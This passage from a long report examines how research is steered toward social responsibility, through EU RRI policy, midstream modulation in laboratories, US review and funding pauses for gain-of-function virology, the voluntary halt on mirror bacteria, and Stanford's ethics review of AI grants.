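Critics can point to the missing criteria and the researchers who had never heard of RRI as evidence that the Commission attached a label to a programme whose main purpose remained economic. Lindner and colleagues, who are sympathetic to RRI, partly support this view. They argue that fear of falling behind competitors in science and technology has dominated EU research policy for decades and crowded out other aims.

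Defenders reply that institutions change slowly, and that a survey of a whole programme will miss the places where they have changed. Peter and colleagues found that researchers whose organisations supported RRI with money or dedicated staff were more active in it. In one of the case studies they collected, scientists in 11 countries worked with fishermen to plan fisheries research, collect data and discuss the results. Together they developed a winter ban on shrimp fishing, which cost money at first but helped to secure the stock. The fishermen plainly influenced more than the wording, but this work had begun before Horizon 2020, and MoRRI was looking for cases of responsible practice whether or not anyone had called them RRI.

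The Human Brain Project is a better-known and more ambiguous example. From 2013 to 2023, mostly under Horizon 2020, the EU supported this effort to simulate the brain and build shared computing tools for neuroscience. The project had its own ethics and society division, staffed by philosophers and social scientists. They held foresight seminars and public consultations, recruited scientists in other divisions as ethics rapporteurs, and in 2018 published an opinion on political, security, intelligence and military uses of brain research. Most projects gave their researchers far less contact with people whose job was to raise such questions.

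The biggest change in the Human Brain Project's scientific direction came only after other scientists revolted, with its funding at risk. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project, partly because its leaders had moved cognitive neuroscience out of the core programme. After a mediator's report in 2015, the project reformed its management and brought cognitive neuroscience back. The ethics division helped with safeguards and gave the project a lasting capacity for reflection, but it did not bring about this change.

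### Horizon Europe and the programme after it

Horizon Europe, which runs from 2021 to 2027, has no dedicated budget line for RRI. Braun and Griessler objected to the omission in *More democratic research and innovation*, while the programme was still a proposal. Lindner and colleagues describe the political commitment to RRI as significantly reduced. Even SUPER MoRRI dropped the term as the main heading on its public website and organised the material under open science, gender equality, public engagement, and research ethics and integrity.

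Those headings are mostly the old keys, and some of them survived well. CORDIS's *Citizen science* notes that the Pact for Research and Innovation, which EU governments adopted in November 2021, made societal responsibility a main principle. Horizon Europe also funds REINFORCING, a project that supports organisations that want to work in this way. Gender equality gained leverage because, since 2022, universities, public bodies and research organisations in the EU and associated countries have needed a gender equality plan to be eligible for a grant. A university can lose the money for lacking a plan, which it never could for a weak paragraph on public engagement. The rule applies only to the institution, though, so a university with an excellent plan can propose any project.

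In July 2025 the Commission proposed €175 billion for the next programme, also called Horizon Europe, which would run from 2028 to 2034. It would be closely tied to a new European Competitiveness Fund, so its design would give even more weight to the economic aim that Lindner and colleagues blame for crowding out RRI.

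## Social scientists and ethics discussions inside laboratories

Most researchers with a Horizon 2020 grant encountered the European Union's ideas about responsibility on an application form, if at all. Some social scientists have instead gone into laboratories to discuss decisions with researchers while the researchers are making them. The best-documented method is midstream modulation, which Erik Fisher developed as a doctoral student at the University of Colorado. A 2003 US law had called for research on societal concerns to become part of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on a scale of billionths of a metre, but there was no precedent for doing so.

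In *Midstream Modulation of Technology*, Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham (2006) described research and development as the midstream, between the upstream work of governments and funders, who set policy and choose projects, and the downstream, where regulators and markets deal with the products. Midstream modulation means making small adjustments to work already under way. On a poster from the same year, *Integrating Societal Concerns into Nanotechnology Research*, Fisher wrote that funding and regulation settle "whether" to have a product, while decisions during research settle "how" to shape it. Because midstream modulation starts after someone else has approved the project, it should rarely lead to a change of project, even when it works as intended.

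### Twelve weeks of questions

An outsider, usually a social scientist or philosopher, joins a laboratory for about 12 weeks. The outsider interviews each participant about the social side of the work at the start and repeats the questions at the end. In between, the outsider meets each participant about once a week, attends group meetings and watches experiments. In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) describes spending 8 to 12 hours a week among the people he was studying.

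At each meeting the pair pick a decision that the researcher is facing and work through a sheet of paper with four boxes:

- **Opportunity:** the decision the researcher has to make.
- **Considerations:** whatever bears on it, such as cost, safety or a supervisor's wishes.
- **Alternatives:** the other things the researcher could do.
- **Outcomes:** the option the researcher will probably choose, and its likely consequences.

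They return to earlier boxes as new points come up. Even a narrow question, such as whether to repeat a routine test, can lead from time and money to what the supervisor expects, and then to how sure a scientist should be of a result.

Fisher distinguished three stages of modulation. In de facto modulation, social factors influence a technical decision without the researcher noticing. Modulation becomes reflexive when the researcher notices the influence, and deliberate when the researcher acts on it. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) illustrates the stages with teamwork. Collaborators affect the direction of a project, the researcher recognises that teamwork matters to good laboratory practice, and the team then organises its teamwork to improve the research. The example suggests that a researcher can reach the deliberate stage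 without changing anything that matters to people outside the laboratory.

Flipse tried the method on five researchers at the Dutch company DSM, who were designing a microbial process to replace a petrochemical one. He added an economic perspective to the sheet because he thought social and technical considerations alone would not be enough in industry. By the end, all five regarded reflection on social and ethical aspects as part of their job. Flipse and his co-authors suggested tying these aspects to the indicators companies use to measure innovation, which would give them some weight after the outsider had left.

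### From Colorado to thirty laboratories

In his first study, Fisher spent 12 weeks with three graduate engineering researchers at Colorado. He wanted to make them aware that they could decide differently, but did not try to change their decisions. One of them nevertheless changed several decisions, according to a summary of the work by Fisher and his adviser Roop Mahajan on the web page *nanotechnology and society*.

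Fisher later used one case from Colorado to train other social scientists. The anthropologist Anthony Stavrianakis, who attended the training, retells it in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015). A doctoral researcher had remarked that his experimental material was "messy". His laboratory director's design specified only that material. Over several weeks the researcher and Fisher discussed why he used it and what could replace it, and he switched to a substitute that was better for both the experiment and the environment. The switch also opened a new line of inquiry for the laboratory. In terms of the four levels, it was mainly a change of safeguards. The new line of inquiry went beyond that, but there is no sign that anyone reconsidered what the research was for.

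Fisher found that graduate students had considerable influence over technical decisions, so they were a sensible choice for studying those decisions. They were less well placed to question a project's purpose. They told him that societal concerns were the group leader's responsibility, and they found it much easier to name possible benefits of their work than possible harms.

In 2009 Fisher, by then at Arizona State University, began a larger programme called Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR), with money from the US National Science Foundation. Ten doctoral students were each to study two comparable laboratories in different places. The programme grew from the planned 20 studies to 30, in 13 countries. Fisher's final report, which the grants database Grantome reproduces, gives these results:

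- In 93% of the studies, researchers came to see their work differently.
- In 83%, they deliberated more about values.
- In 66%, they adjusted laboratory procedures or research directions.

The social scientists could decide how much to use the four-box sheet. Eleven used it often, eleven used it occasionally and eight did not use it to structure their conversations. Fisher recorded practical adjustments in 90% of the 22 laboratory studies that used the sheet, or about 20, and in none of the other eight.

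The social scientists may have used the sheet most in laboratories that were already more ready to change, which would make this evidence for it weaker than it looks. The people who ran the conversations also recorded their effects. The 66% figure combines changes in procedure with changes in research direction, so it cannot show how often the direction changed.

### What the laboratories changed

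The individual cases are more informative. Some appear in Schuurbiers's article and in Fisher's final report, and others in the programme's annual report, Fisher and Guston's *STIR* (2012).

| Change | Level of effect |
|---|---|
| A laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours | None of the four: a gain in efficiency |
| A microbiologist found a calculating error while explaining his work | None of the four: a gain in accuracy |
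| A researcher studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates moved from "wet" to "dry" cycle tests | None of the four: a better method for the same question |
| A genetics laboratory started a newsletter for patients | Closest to wording: new communication about the work |
| Laboratory members began wearing their protective coats again | Safeguards, for staff |
| An environmental engineer stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste | Safeguards, for the public |
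| A director said it might soon be time to reconsider the research agenda | Reflection |

The efficiency gains don't fit any of the four levels because the project keeps the same purpose, description and safeguards and only runs more efficiently. This is welcome if the purpose is good, but if it is doubtful, the social scientist has helped the group achieve it sooner. Fisher took such gains as evidence that creativity and responsiveness to society can reinforce each other. The gains also helped the social scientists win acceptance, since Schuurbiers found that researchers would discuss broader questions only once they saw that the conversations helped their own work.

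The safeguards are more clearly the kind of change policymakers wanted. Schuurbiers had noticed that people who wore two pairs of gloves to protect themselves from a toxic chemical were opening cupboards without taking off the outer pair. When he mentioned this at a group meeting, people argued about safety rules, including the one on coats, which nobody seemed to obey. A few days later, several people were wearing coats. The environmental engineer had at first called the discussion of waste "a waste of time", but soon afterwards he changed his practice and called a meeting to decide whether the material was hazardous. The group could not settle the question.

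Schuurbiers also wanted researchers to question the values behind their work, which he called second-order learning. His four main participants, two in Delft and two in Arizona, were doctoral students in molecular biology. Another four, the controls, gave interviews only at the beginning and end. One of the Delft students had chosen to put a mouse gene into a micro-organism when a human gene would also have worked. He had discussed the choice with his supervisors in technical terms, but told Schuurbiers that he was uneasy about putting "a piece of human" into a microbe. The conversation brought out a moral reason, which the supervisors had not discussed, for a choice the student had already made.

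Discussions of whether the research was worth doing had less effect on what anyone did. The students thought that society benefited from research in general, but several struggled to say how it would benefit from theirs. They argued that nobody can predict useful results, so scientists should be free to follow their curiosity, though private organisations with practical aims funded most of their projects. Schuurbiers pointed out this tension, and the students became interested in it. He concedes that the value of these discussions did not lie mainly in "directly observable changes in practice".

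A year and a half after Schuurbiers left Arizona, the laboratory's director told the STIR team that only some of the practical changes had lasted. In the director's view, changes lasted only if they were connected with what motivated the student's own research.

### Researchers working on COVID-19

Social scientists are still using the method. *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration* (Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn, 2026) describes its use in a German project on how the coronavirus spreads through air and how to clean the air. Lahari Yaddanapudi, a public health researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, ran the sessions between September 2023 and February 2024. She recruited five early-career researchers, one of whom left after five weeks for lack of time.

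- One came to recognise the public's role in deciding which science gets money, and looked for ways to make the product more cost-effective.
- Another had counted only project partners and companies as stakeholders, and by the end included anyone in a public space. This participant also started a redistribution of project money within the research group.
- A third had talked about making data easier for non-scientists to understand. In the final interview this researcher spoke of people's fear and anger during the pandemic, and of scientists' duty to communicate.
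- The fourth had regarded public engagement as time lost from the laboratory, but came to see it as a source of encouragement and planned to present results at an open day.

Most of this is reflection or a new attitude to communication. The open day was still a plan when the study ended. Making a product cheaper may let more people buy it, which is a benefit, but it doesn't change the product's purpose. No participant dropped or redirected a project, though there may have been no reason to, since the aim was to make indoor air safer.

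Yaddanapudi and her co-authors acknowledge that they cannot easily separate the effect of the sessions from ordinary professional development, and that 12 weeks is too short to reveal lasting change. The fourth participant's enthusiasm followed kind comments from the public, which might have caused it even without the sessions. Participants who have discussed society with the same interviewer for three months may also be able to guess which answers she hopes to hear.

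### A randomised trial

A control group deals with some of these problems. Plemmons, Baranski and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized trial of a lab-embedded discourse intervention to improve research ethics*, tested a much shorter training on 184 members of 34 science and engineering laboratories, 30 at the University of California, Riverside, and four at Scripps Research. They randomly assigned whole laboratories, mostly within departments, either to receive the training or only to answer the surveys.

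The training consisted of two sessions, one of 90 minutes and one of an hour, two weeks apart. The first dealt with managing data and the second with deciding who should be an author of a paper. Trainers led a discussion of one of the laboratory's own projects rather than lecturing on right and wrong. A junior member helped them so that the head of the laboratory would not dominate. The trainers also demonstrated a free online tool for storing data and recording each person's contribution.

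About four and a half months later, Plemmons and colleagues compared how answers had changed in the two groups. They measured the training's effect on answers to three questions in log odds, where zero means no effect. Raising *e* to the power of each effect gives the factor by which the training multiplied the odds of a higher answer.

| Survey question | Log odds | Odds multiplied by | P value |
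|---|---|---|---|
| Have discussions in the laboratory changed your views on ethical research practices? | 0.76 | 2.1 | 0.035 |
| Does the laboratory have an authorship policy? | 2.13 | 8.4 | below 0.001 |
| Does it have a data management policy? | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.93 |

Plemmons and colleagues point out that the training may have taught people to recognise an authorship policy they already had, so the large effect on authorship does not necessarily mean that laboratories wrote new policies.

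They also combined other questions into six scales. Trained participants reported that ethics was more relevant to their work, that discussions were more respectful and that there were fewer disagreements. They said they better understood the reasons for authorship and data policies, and attached more importance to preserving research materials. On every scale, the estimated probability of a favourable effect was above 95%. The article gives the sizes of these effects only in a chart.

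None of the reported outcomes concerned the choice of project or what a laboratory's finished work could do. The training did not cover those subjects, so the trial is not evidence that such discussions have no effect on them. However, it provides better evidence than the STIR studies that a short discussion can change how people describe their laboratory's culture months later.

Even that finding comes from laboratories that were unusually willing to take part. The team invited 458 laboratories at Riverside, offering each $1,000 for student travel, and 7% completed the study. Only 121 of the 184 participants answered both the first and last surveys, and people in the trained group were somewhat less likely to answer the last one. Participants reported all the outcomes themselves. Still, the trial shows that researchers can randomise laboratories.

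### Wynne's objection

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, thought supporters of midstream modulation focused too narrowly on the laboratory. In *Lab Work Goes Social, and Vice Versa* (2011), a commentary on Schuurbiers's article, he praised the method but argued that funders, industrial users and other outsiders shape a laboratory's work before any experiment starts. Scientists who become more thoughtful may still be unable to change the direction of their research if those outsiders don't change too.

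His example was British research on genetically modified crops. Public opposition grew from the mid-1990s, and some protesters destroyed field trials. In 2004 a review for the main public funder of crop science accepted that the funder should take public concerns into account and give greater priority to research that did not involve genetic modification. A funding initiative began to do this in 2007. The scientists who responded to the public did so "in committee rooms, not laboratories", and their decisions changed which experiments laboratories would do.

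If Wynne's account is right, this was a change of project across a whole field, far larger than any change in a STIR study. The review drew on research into public attitudes that he had helped to carry out, so he was not a detached observer. But the difference is what one would expect from Fisher's own division between "whether" and "how". Wynne proposed that social scientists identify the funders, sponsors and users who matter most to a laboratory, ask them to go through similar exercises, and at least document any refusal.

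Supporters of the method largely accept this. Schuurbiers wrote that work in laboratories would benefit from parallel activities in institutions and policy. Fisher, Mahajan and Mitcham had presented the method from the start as a complement to upstream public involvement, arguing that researchers still have to turn outside concerns into technical decisions when the public is not present.

### Friction in Basel

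Stavrianakis, who criticised STIR, was one of its ten doctoral students. In 2009 he joined a laboratory in Basel that engineered biological systems to make valuable chemicals. Its members associated ethics with stem cells and, since they worked with bacteria or without cells, saw no ethical issues in their own research. One scientist there asked him why scientists had made a glowing pig, then answered his own question: "They did it because they could; because it was fun!" Stavrianakis asked whether the scientist's own work needed any further justification, and the scientist said it did not.

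Stavrianakis used the four-box sheet with a researcher who was improving the production of a possible antibiotic. The project's justification was the spread of drug-resistant infections, but few drug companies were investing in antibiotics. Under "alternatives", the researcher suggested approaching cosmetics firms, since the drug also worked against acne. The two recorded this possible change in the project's purpose, from saving lives to treating acne, without examining it. Neither the exercise nor the typed copy that Stavrianakis gave him seems to have troubled the researcher, who told Stavrianakis a week or so later that a large pharmaceutical company had hired him.

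Stavrianakis thinks the method produces this result because it keeps the social scientist within the laboratory's existing aims. Yaddanapudi and colleagues say that the outsider should draw out participants' own values and avoid introducing others. Under that rule, a participant who sees no problem with a project's purpose is unlikely to have it challenged. Schuurbiers raised ethical questions of his own, but he knew that as a guest he depended on his hosts' goodwill and had no "jurisdiction" if they disagreed. Unlike Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, an embedded social scientist cannot hold back a grant.

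According to Stavrianakis, Fisher replied that scientists are highly autonomous and that attempts to control them from outside had been "ineffective". A method that laboratories will tolerate can at least change something. At a workshop in 2010, Fisher told Schuurbiers that some of Schuurbiers's examples of second-order learning did not convince him, and asked why he should care about them if they had no consequences. His demand for consequences is fair, but the ones that are easiest to demonstrate in 12 weeks are practical improvements that the laboratory already wants.

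Fisher and Guston give a more favourable picture of Stavrianakis's studies. They report that one of his participants, who at first worried that talk of ethics would threaten her research, later said she could imagine the two working well together. Both accounts can be true, because a scientist may become more comfortable with ethics precisely when it does not threaten the project.

Some of the friction probably came from the social scientist's position as an outsider. In *Left to their own devices*, Balmer and Bulpin describe working with a student team in an international synthetic biology competition. A sociologist who was a co-investigator on the project's grant had appointed Balmer to guide the team's work on social questions. The team treated him as the equal of its science and engineering advisers, which he and Bulpin think made the students more willing to put time and energy into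 that work. A social scientist who shares a grant may also have a say in the proposal, before anyone has settled what the project will be.

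## Reviews and voluntary halts in high-risk biology

A government that pays for research can withhold the money, as the United States has done since 2014 with a whole line of work in virology. This work is a small, disputed part of gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter an organism to give it a new trait or strengthen an existing one. Here the organism is a pathogen, and the alteration might make it spread more easily among people or make them more ill. Defenders of the work hope to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic, while critics fear that an altered strain could escape and cause one.

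### From a voluntary halt to a funding pause

In early 2012, influenza researchers agreed to stop experiments that made H5N1 bird flu able to pass through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people. Two groups had already done such experiments and published them later that year. The halt was first set for 60 days but lasted about a year, as The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* recounts, and then the work resumed. In 2013, peer reviewers for NIH, the US medical research funder, judged two more projects on the spread of bird flu worth funding.

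In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent live anthrax bacteria to another laboratory, believing they had killed them. In July, researchers at the Food and Drug Administration found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room. These accidents did not involve enhanced viruses, but they led the US government to stop releasing new money that October for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them. SARS and MERS are severe respiratory diseases caused by coronaviruses.

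The U.S. Government (2014) said that work under federal contracts had stopped, while researchers with existing grants were only asked to pause. The head of a funding agency could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Officials expected to spend 12 months weighing the risks and benefits, but the pause lasted more than three years.

NIH first wrote to the leaders of 18 projects and eventually counted 21 affected by the pause. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, NIH director Francis Collins later said that 10 of these had received exemptions, so they could go ahead before the pause ended.

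For the others, the effect went beyond wording and temporarily changed the research itself. The two bird flu projects from 2013 kept their awards, but NIH had the researchers spend the money on work the pause did not cover. They did not get funds for the original experiments until 2019.

### The 2017 review framework

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an expert committee that advises the government, recommended in 2016 that a small subset of gain-of-function research face an extra review before funding. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, adopted such a review, usually called the Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO) framework, and the pause ended.

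The framework covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is probably both highly virulent and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people. It counts as enhanced if someone has increased its virulence or its ability to spread. Review took place in stages:

1. Ordinary peer reviewers judged the proposal's scientific merit.
2. The funding agency decided whether the work was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen.
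3. If so, it referred the proposal to a panel of HHS officials with expertise in fields such as biosafety, law and ethics.
4. The panel recommended funding, changes or refusal, and the agency made the final decision.

*Public Health Preparedness* (2023), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, lists the P3CO panel's eight criteria. The panel had to find, among other things, that the potential benefits of the research justified the risks, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, and that the research was ethically justifiable. These criteria went further than those for the SPICE balloon, which tested whether the team had deliberated properly, because the P3CO panel could conclude that an experiment should not take place at all.

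The HHS P3CO panel reviewed four projects, all referred by NIH. ASPR, the HHS office that coordinated the panel, reports the outcomes on its page *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*.

| Referred | Subject | Panel's finding | Outcome | Level of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Airborne spread of H7N9 bird flu | Acceptable with changes | Funded, with the changes as conditions | Safeguards |
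| 2018 | Spread of bird flu in mammals | Acceptable with changes | Funded, with the changes as conditions | Safeguards |
| 2019 | A network of influenza research centres | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded only the other work | Project |
| 2024 | Unpublished; mainly enhanced-pathogen work | Enhanced-pathogen work not acceptable as proposed | NIH funded none of it | Project |

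GAO's 2023 report gives a different account of the influenza centres. According to GAO, the panel found the proposal acceptable with extra safeguards, and NIH funded it after a revision replaced the enhanced-pathogen work with other methods. The risky work was removed in both accounts, but they differ on whether the panel had objected to it. If GAO is right, NIH and the researchers went further than the panel had asked.

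Two of the four reviews therefore ended with NIH declining to fund the enhanced-pathogen work, a stronger record than most devices in this field have. But the panel received only four referrals in about seven years, and critics wanted to know which projects had never been referred to it.

### Who decides what the panel sees

All four referrals came from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funds most research of this kind. A programme officer there picked out proposals that might qualify, and an internal committee decided which to refer. The panel had no power to select proposals for review itself.

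GAO's main objection was that HHS had never defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. HHS and CDC officials agreed that more clarity would help. NIH officials called the criteria well defined, but NIAID had written its own guidance on applying them, in which it instructed staff to err on the side of inclusion.

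The definition also excluded surveillance, vaccine development, and natural pathogens, however dangerous. A project that made a mild virus moderately dangerous could fall outside the rules too. HHS kept the names of panel members secret, partly because staff had received threats, so outsiders could not judge the panel's expertise.

The best-known dispute concerned a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that studied bat coronaviruses with partners in Wuhan, China. NIAID had decided that the work was not gain-of-function research. In a news-service story carried by Village News (2021), HHS confirmed that the panel reviewed only grants that funders flagged, and the framework did not require it to check NIAID's decision. Whether or not it was right, NIAID had decided that research it wanted to fund needed no further review.

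In January 2023 NSABB (2023) presented an evaluation of P3CO. It proposed a broader definition and an end to the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work. Scientists who had called for reform the previous summer welcomed several of the board's recommendations in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Response to the NSABB Document* (2023).

The low number of referrals does not prove that NIAID let dangerous work through. According to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), when NIAID's committee found that a proposal needed the panel's review, the researchers could go ahead with the review, remove or modify the work that triggered it, or submit a new proposal. Some may have dropped an experiment to avoid the delay, and that change would not appear in the list of four. HHS could help settle the question by publishing how many proposals its agencies reviewed and how many they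 turned down or changed because of the risk. GAO recommended a similar step, and HHS neither agreed nor disagreed.

### What the scientists say they lose

Many microbiologists think the greater danger is that reviews and pauses will delay work against disease. This objection grows stronger as the rules get broader. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 under a new presidential order. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some studied antibodies and had no direct connection with a pathogen. The article also quotes Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, who believes the latest policy is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

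The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) said the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should pay for safer facilities and better training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness.

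How much is lost in a halt depends on what the research would have produced, and experts disagree about that. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said that gain-of-function work on dangerous pathogens had advanced scientific knowledge, but only four thought it had helped lead to vaccines or treatments. One of the others argued that developers respond to threats found in nature, and that nobody knows whether a strain made in a laboratory will ever appear in nature.

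The risk is just as hard to measure. None of the publications GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that definitely came from such research, though some raised the possibility that COVID-19 did. One of GAO's eight experts considered that origin proven "beyond a reasonable doubt". A panel weighing benefits against risks therefore has little firm evidence on either side. The delays are easier to establish. A deliberation planned for one year took three, and the two bird flu projects waited about five years for funding.

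### The rules since 2024

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy to replace P3CO. It widened the range of pathogens and experiments covered, and made researchers and their institutions responsible for identifying risky work before the funder did. *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (Kuiken, 2024) listed waiting to see how agencies applied the policy as an option for Congress. Agencies barely had a chance to apply it, because on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days. The order also suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

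The replacement took more than 14 months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for research that has any of seven outcomes if the altered organism could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, helping it resist treatment and recreating an extinct one. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of its kind.

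Work that only might have such an outcome can still be funded, but a single independent body must first review it and make a recommendation. Under the policy's revised referral step, lead researchers must state in writing whether their proposal falls within the rules, their institution must certify the answer, and the funding agency must look for cases they have missed. The independent body may then audit a random sample of up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Researchers who fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

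The audit is the most useful of these changes, because P3CO gave its panel no way to check what the funder had decided not to send. But the person who now makes the first judgement has the most to gain from answering no. Funding also depends heavily on how an experiment is classified. An experiment with "a substantial risk" of producing one of the seven outcomes cannot be funded, while one that "could potentially" produce it can be funded after review, and people may reasonably disagree about which description fits a given experiment. According to a footnote, reviewers should weigh possible medical benefits against the harm even when applying the ban.

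The article on 虎嗅网 quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of this research, as saying that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, had criticised both the 2025 order and proposed legislation for concentrating on the proposal stage, even though risks change as the science advances. The new policy partly meets his objection by requiring researchers to keep reassessing their work, stop at once if it may have become dangerous, and then tell the funder within 24 hours.

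In late 2026 the suspension is still in force alongside the policy meant to end it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says that projects flagged in 2025 must stay paused until there is detailed guidance and the review body exists. The notice gives agencies 120 days to publish that guidance, until mid-November 2026, but the policy itself allows 180 days, until mid-January 2027. The ban covers only federally funded research. Institutions that receive federal money must report similar work paid for by others, but stopping privately funded research altogether would take an act of Congress.

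### The scientists who gave up mirror bacteria

In the virus cases, officials intervened in a field that already had grants, laboratories and published results, whereas the scientists who turned against making mirror bacteria did so before anyone had made any.

Many of the molecules in living things can take two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and natural DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Biologists found the idea attractive as a test of how life works. Companies might also grow such cells in vats to make drugs, since natural viruses could not infect them.

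In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should make mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would be safe. They published a technical report of about 300 pages at the same time. The group included Nobel laureates, immunologists, ecologists and several leading builders of synthetic cells. One member, Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave up that aim after studying the risks. Most of the other signatories had no such project.

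No ethics panel or funder had told her to stop. Evidence from fields outside synthetic biology persuaded the group. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go largely undetected in people, animals and plants. The viruses and many of the predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. A biologist who knew only how to build the cell could easily have missed these dangers, and some had assumed that the organism would be too poorly suited to the natural world to survive.

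Circumstances also made a halt easier. The group thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, so no company had a product to defend and few careers depended on making the bacterium. Scientists had foreseen a serious harm while change was still easy, which Collingridge thought unusual. Adamala could also continue building ordinary synthetic cells, whereas an influenza researcher whose laboratory specialises in how viruses spread would have to give up far more.

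Others have since taken up the proposal. The Institut Pasteur hosted an international conference on the subject in Paris in June 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium, but neither could bind anyone. The US policy of July 2026 has more force because a footnote bars federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against creating them by September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether to ban the work at this stage.

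Part of the disagreement is about where to stop. The *Science* article did not object to mirror-image molecules, some of which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which cells use to make proteins, would help chemists produce such drugs, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. The US ban applies to creating the organism and exempts most purely computational design, so researchers could still do much of the work that would make a mirror bacterium feasible. The decision not to build one would then have to hold when building it had become much easier. Oppenheimer's committee found its objections to the hydrogen bomb weakening in the same situation.

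## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: no funds before review

Institutional review boards (IRBs), which protect people who take part in studies, do not review most AI research at American universities. In 2020 Stanford University set up a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review, for some of this research. It covers grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which does not release the money until applicants have completed the review.

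### What institutional review boards leave out

Institutional review boards (IRBs) grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which doctors left Black men untreated to observe the disease. The federal regulations for these boards, known as the Common Rule, cover research on human subjects, so a board may decide that a study of an algorithm is outside its remit. Even when a study has participants, the board "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying the findings when it weighs the risks. *Ethics & Society Review*, the web page of Stanford University's panel, quotes this rule and notes that boards generally take it as a reason not to review risks to society.

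David Magnus, a bioethicist who helped found the panel, gave an example in the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. A team developing wearable robots had thought carefully about the risks to the people who would test them, but had not considered the privacy problems that would arise once people wore the robots outside the laboratory.

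Changing the Common Rule could also close the gap. Elisa Hurley, then head of PRIM&R, a US association for research ethics professionals, raised both possibilities in PRIM&R's *Taking Seriously the Downstream Risks of Research*. One reader replied that boards must already weigh the importance of the knowledge a study will produce, and could count foreseeable harm against it. But the reader had also learned at a PRIM&R meeting that some IRB staff would regard research supporting gun control as harmful. A board required to judge the social effects of every study could easily end up judging studies by their politics.

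The Stanford panel began with a rejected grant application. In an email about it, Debra Satz, a philosopher and dean, remarked on the gap in ethics review. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist, turned her remark into a plan to tie review to funding. Voluntary advice reaches only the researchers who ask for it, and statements written at publication come after the important choices. Because most AI researchers at Stanford needed funding but not an IRB's approval, a review tied to funding could reach them before their work began.

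### From statement to money

The review has six steps:

1. Applicants submit a statement of their project's risks to society along with the grant proposal.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and chooses the ones it would like to fund.
3. At least two members of a faculty panel read each chosen proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see the comments but not the scores.
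4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It clears some projects with comments only and asks the other teams to respond.
5. A chair of the panel handles the exchange. The team's written replies, including any promises, become an addendum to its statement.
6. The panel makes a recommendation to HAI, which decides.

The statement has two parts. Applicants first describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to other parts of the world. They then set out principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

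The exchange usually takes one to two weeks, so waiting is unlikely to end a project in the way it helped to end the SPICE balloon test. The panel sees only projects that HAI already wants to fund. This saves the panelists time, but they cannot recommend a safer proposal that HAI has turned down.

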